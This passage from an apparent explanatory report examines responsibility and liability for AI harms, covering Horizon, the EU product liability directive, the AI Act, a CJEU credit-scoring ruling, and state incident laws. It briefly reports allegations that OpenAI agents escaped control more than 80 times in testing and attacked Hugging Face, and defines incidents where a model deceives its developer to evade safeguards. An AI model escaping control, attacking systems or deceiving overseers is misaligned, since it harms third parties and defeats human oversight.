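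| Public accountability | Officials cannot explain why they trusted the detector, because the company keeps its test results secret | Something, but officials would still need access to the company's evidence |
| Active responsibility | Nobody sees it as their job to compare diagnoses with what later happens to patients | Almost nothing |

Explanations therefore help most with the conversation between the doctor and the farmer. They help less with deciding whether anyone is to blame, because an expert may come to understand, months later, a mistake that nobody could have predicted. Blame doesn't always require an explanation, either. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would hold a manager responsible for putting a car on public roads while knowing that nobody could predict its behaviour well enough. The manager's ignorance of how the car works is part of what makes the decision wrong.

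Public accountability often fails for reasons that have little to do with neural networks. A network that was easier to understand would not, for example, make a private contractor publish its tests. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of contractors who could not or would not explain failures in the digital systems that some American states used to allocate welfare benefits.

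Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Some decisions are tragic because every option sacrifices something important, and handing them to a machine may spare people a heavy burden. Choosing between missed cancers and false alarms is arguably such a decision. But the detector's designers had already made that choice when they set the balance between the two errors, so the detector did not relieve anyone of it.

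Santoni de Sio and Mecacci prefer to prevent gaps in responsibility by deciding in advance who will answer for a system. One of their conditions, which they call tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand its abilities and limits. That person must also recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does. Before the clinic tests its first patient, it could appoint a doctor who knows about the 90 expected false alarms, can stop using the detector if there are more, and will meet the patients who receive wrong results.

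## What the law requires makers to record, explain and pay for

Courts often have to decide who bears a loss before anyone has explained the error that caused it. If the cause never becomes clear, the side that had to prove it usually loses the case.

Fault liability makes people pay for harm caused by their carelessness, while strict liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product, however careful the manufacturer was. A claimant can rely on both. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), written for a Californian court, claims that OpenAI is liable for a design defect and for failing to warn, under both strict liability and negligence.

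### The Post Office and its computer

From 1999 the British Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon was conventional software that did not use machine learning. When it showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. It also prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting. British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon.

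Some of the shortfalls did not exist. In a fault that became known in 2015, a screen froze while a subpostmaster was recording a transfer of £8,000, and each press of the Enter key recorded the transfer again. The four entries totalled £32,000, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. Anyone who saw the duplicate entries could have understood the error, but subpostmasters did not have the code or Fujitsu's list of known faults.

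A change in the law of evidence made the Post Office's computer records harder to challenge. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer's records had to show that it had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, which had become hard to meet, and courts went back to presuming that a computer works unless there is evidence that it does not. Defendants therefore needed evidence of a fault, and most of it was held by the Post Office and Fujitsu, which had supplied the system.

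The presumption is reasonable for traffic lights, where a fault is usually obvious. It is much weaker for large software. Suppose in one month, out of 10,000 branches, five show a shortfall because of theft and five because of a software fault. Horizon is correct for 99.95% of branches, but it is wrong for half of those showing a shortfall, and only those end up in court.

In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon contained faults that could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and an Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024. Even if a programmer can always find and fix an error in written code, as Matthias assumed, that does not help a defendant when the people who know about the error do not disclose it.

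### Europe's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It keeps their principle of strict liability but now defines software as a product. According to DataGuidance's *EU*, the directive's preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

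A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person has a right to expect or that the law requires. A court deciding this must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. If Matthias's lift injured someone, its maker would therefore have a poor defence in arguing that the lift had changed its own settings after installation.

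Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within their control. A product is within a company's control if the company can still send it updates.

The claimant still has to prove three things: the defect, the damage, and the link between them. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can require it in a form that is easy to understand. The order must be proportionate, and the court must consider trade secrets. Several presumptions then help the claimant:

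| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
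| Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the link, or both |

The company may rebut any of these. The last one matters most for neural networks. The preamble's examples of technical complexity include machine learning and cases where a claimant would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. Opacity can therefore help an injured person, but only if they have shown that a defect or causal link is likely.

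Statistics may be enough to show this. Suppose the cancer detector gives false alarms to 90 of 900 healthy patients, and a change of dye raises the number to 360. If the original 90 would have happened anyway, the dye accounts for 270 of the 360, or 75%. A farmer who suffers kidney damage from unnecessary treatment could then argue that the dye problem was the likely cause, without anyone explaining the network's calculation. If the number had risen only to 135, the dye would account for 45 of them, or a third, and the argument would be much weaker. If the number had stayed at 90, the detector might not be defective, since a court considers what the instructions told users to expect.

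### What the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that people do not use purely for work. It compensates only individuals, so Hugging Face could not have used it after OpenAI's agents broke in, even if Hugging Face had been in Europe. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a business selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries even if it is not at fault, but not for money the agent loses. JPMorgan, for example, leaves its customers to bear the losses its agent makes. Neither the executive who misses an expensive meeting because of a lift nor someone wrongly refused a loan would be compensated, unless they could claim under another law.

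Manufacturers also keep a defence similar to Matthias's argument. They escape liability if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance of published research. That time can also include the period when the product was under the manufacturer's control. If a model produced malicious output after training on insecure code, its manufacturer would find the defence hard to use once researchers had published that effect. Countries may remove the defence under certain conditions.

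A correction published in May 2026 clarifies that the directive applies to products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The old rules still apply to earlier products. National governments have until 9 December to pass the necessary laws, and some will be late. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that the Austrian government had not yet put its bill before parliament, although consultation on a draft had ended on 12 November. An injured person generally cannot rely on a directive against a private company, so a claimant in a country that misses the deadline may have only the old law to use.

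The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after recent incidents with AI agents, some of which happened during testing, before any product was on sale. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament are split over such a law.

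### Records that must exist beforehand

A court can order a company to hand over its logs only if the company has kept them. The EU's AI Act therefore sets duties in advance for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, and AI used as a safety component in products such as machinery.

| Duty | What the AI Act requires | How it could help after a wrongly refused loan |
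|---|---|---|
| Logs | The system records events automatically, and the provider and user keep the logs under their control for at least six months | Shows when the system ran and may help to identify what went wrong |
| Instructions | The provider states the system's accuracy, its known risks and how to interpret its output | Shows whether the lender used it as intended |
| Human oversight | Someone can understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it | Identifies who could have stepped in |
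| Technical documentation | The provider describes the design and testing, and keeps the description for ten years | Shows which faults the provider looked for |

The six-month minimum for keeping logs looks short compared with the time limits for product liability claims. An injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and can generally start a case up to ten years after the product went on sale. A patient who discovers a false diagnosis after eight months might find that the company has lawfully deleted the log. The directive requires companies to disclose only evidence they have, so it is uncertain whether a court would presume a defect if the log had been deleted.

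Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its staff updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

- **2 August 2026:** most of the Act's other rules began to apply.
- **2 December 2027:** the duties begin for high-risk uses such as credit scoring.
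- **2 August 2028:** the duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products.

By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards that companies were waiting for, on quality management.

According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act covers a high-risk system already in use on the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. A lender could install a credit-scoring system in November 2027, never significantly change its design, and never have to meet these duties. Different rules apply to systems meant for public authorities. The same amendments let the EU's AI Office order companies under its supervision to explain their systems and keep data, which could preserve evidence that would otherwise be lost.

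### A phone contract for ten euros a month

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated the customer's credit as too poor. The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had made the assessment, to explain it. EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the dispute over what this means reached the EU Court of Justice.

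In February 2025 the Court ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

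This is a counterfactual explanation, which anyone who can run the system can check. It is useful to a customer who wants to know whether a higher income would have helped. But a network may have no principles that its owner could state, and a few counterfactuals would not supply them. The Court did not settle how much a company must find out about its own network before it can claim to have explained it.

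Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company claiming this must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the secret against the customer's rights. An expert may therefore examine the method even if the customer never sees it. A national law cannot decide every such conflict in the company's favour in advance.

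This right covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions a person makes based on a high-risk system's output. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the system's user for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A bank could tell an applicant that the system's score counted for half of the decision and that missed payments were the main concern, without explaining how the network arrived at the score.

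Article 86 applies only to the Act's list of sensitive uses, except critical infrastructure. The cancer detector would normally count as a medical device, a regulated product, so the farmer could not rely on Article 86 for an explanation of the diagnosis. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives the original starting date as 2 August 2026, and according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the amendments left that general date unchanged. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules for the listed uses start only in December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right before then.

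### Reporting incidents in California and New York

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, but some states require the largest AI developers to report serious incidents. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, they must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

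These laws concern extreme dangers. In California, reportable incidents include losing control of an advanced model when this causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The false murder tip in Philadelphia, which the police heard about after 81 days, probably would not have qualified, since it injured nobody. A wrong diagnosis or a refused loan would not qualify either. The reports go to the government, so a person harmed in an incident may still not hear about it.

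### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026) alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. In *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, Huo (2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices.

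No court has ruled on these allegations. A judge could accept that nobody knew the agents would target Hugging Face and still find that OpenAI should have expected some attack of this kind, as a driver with epilepsy should know they might have a seizure.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI admitted to state investigators that agents had escaped its control more than 80 times during tests, but had told the public about only 27 of these cases. If that is right, the state's investigation, which included a subpoena, uncovered at least 53 incidents that the public did not know about. The more of these that happened before the July attack, the more strongly they support the claim of foreseeability.

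OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His first point may not help OpenAI much on foreseeability, since OpenAI could be expected to know about a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

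Bonta relies on California's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights a community shares. Neither claim requires the state to explain how training gave the agents their tendencies. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants the defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, to pay $2,500 for each violation by each of them.

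The penalty would depend on what counts as a violation. If a court counted 53 undisclosed incidents and held both defendants responsible for each, the total would be $265,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. If it instead counted a million misled customers, the same calculation would give $5 billion.
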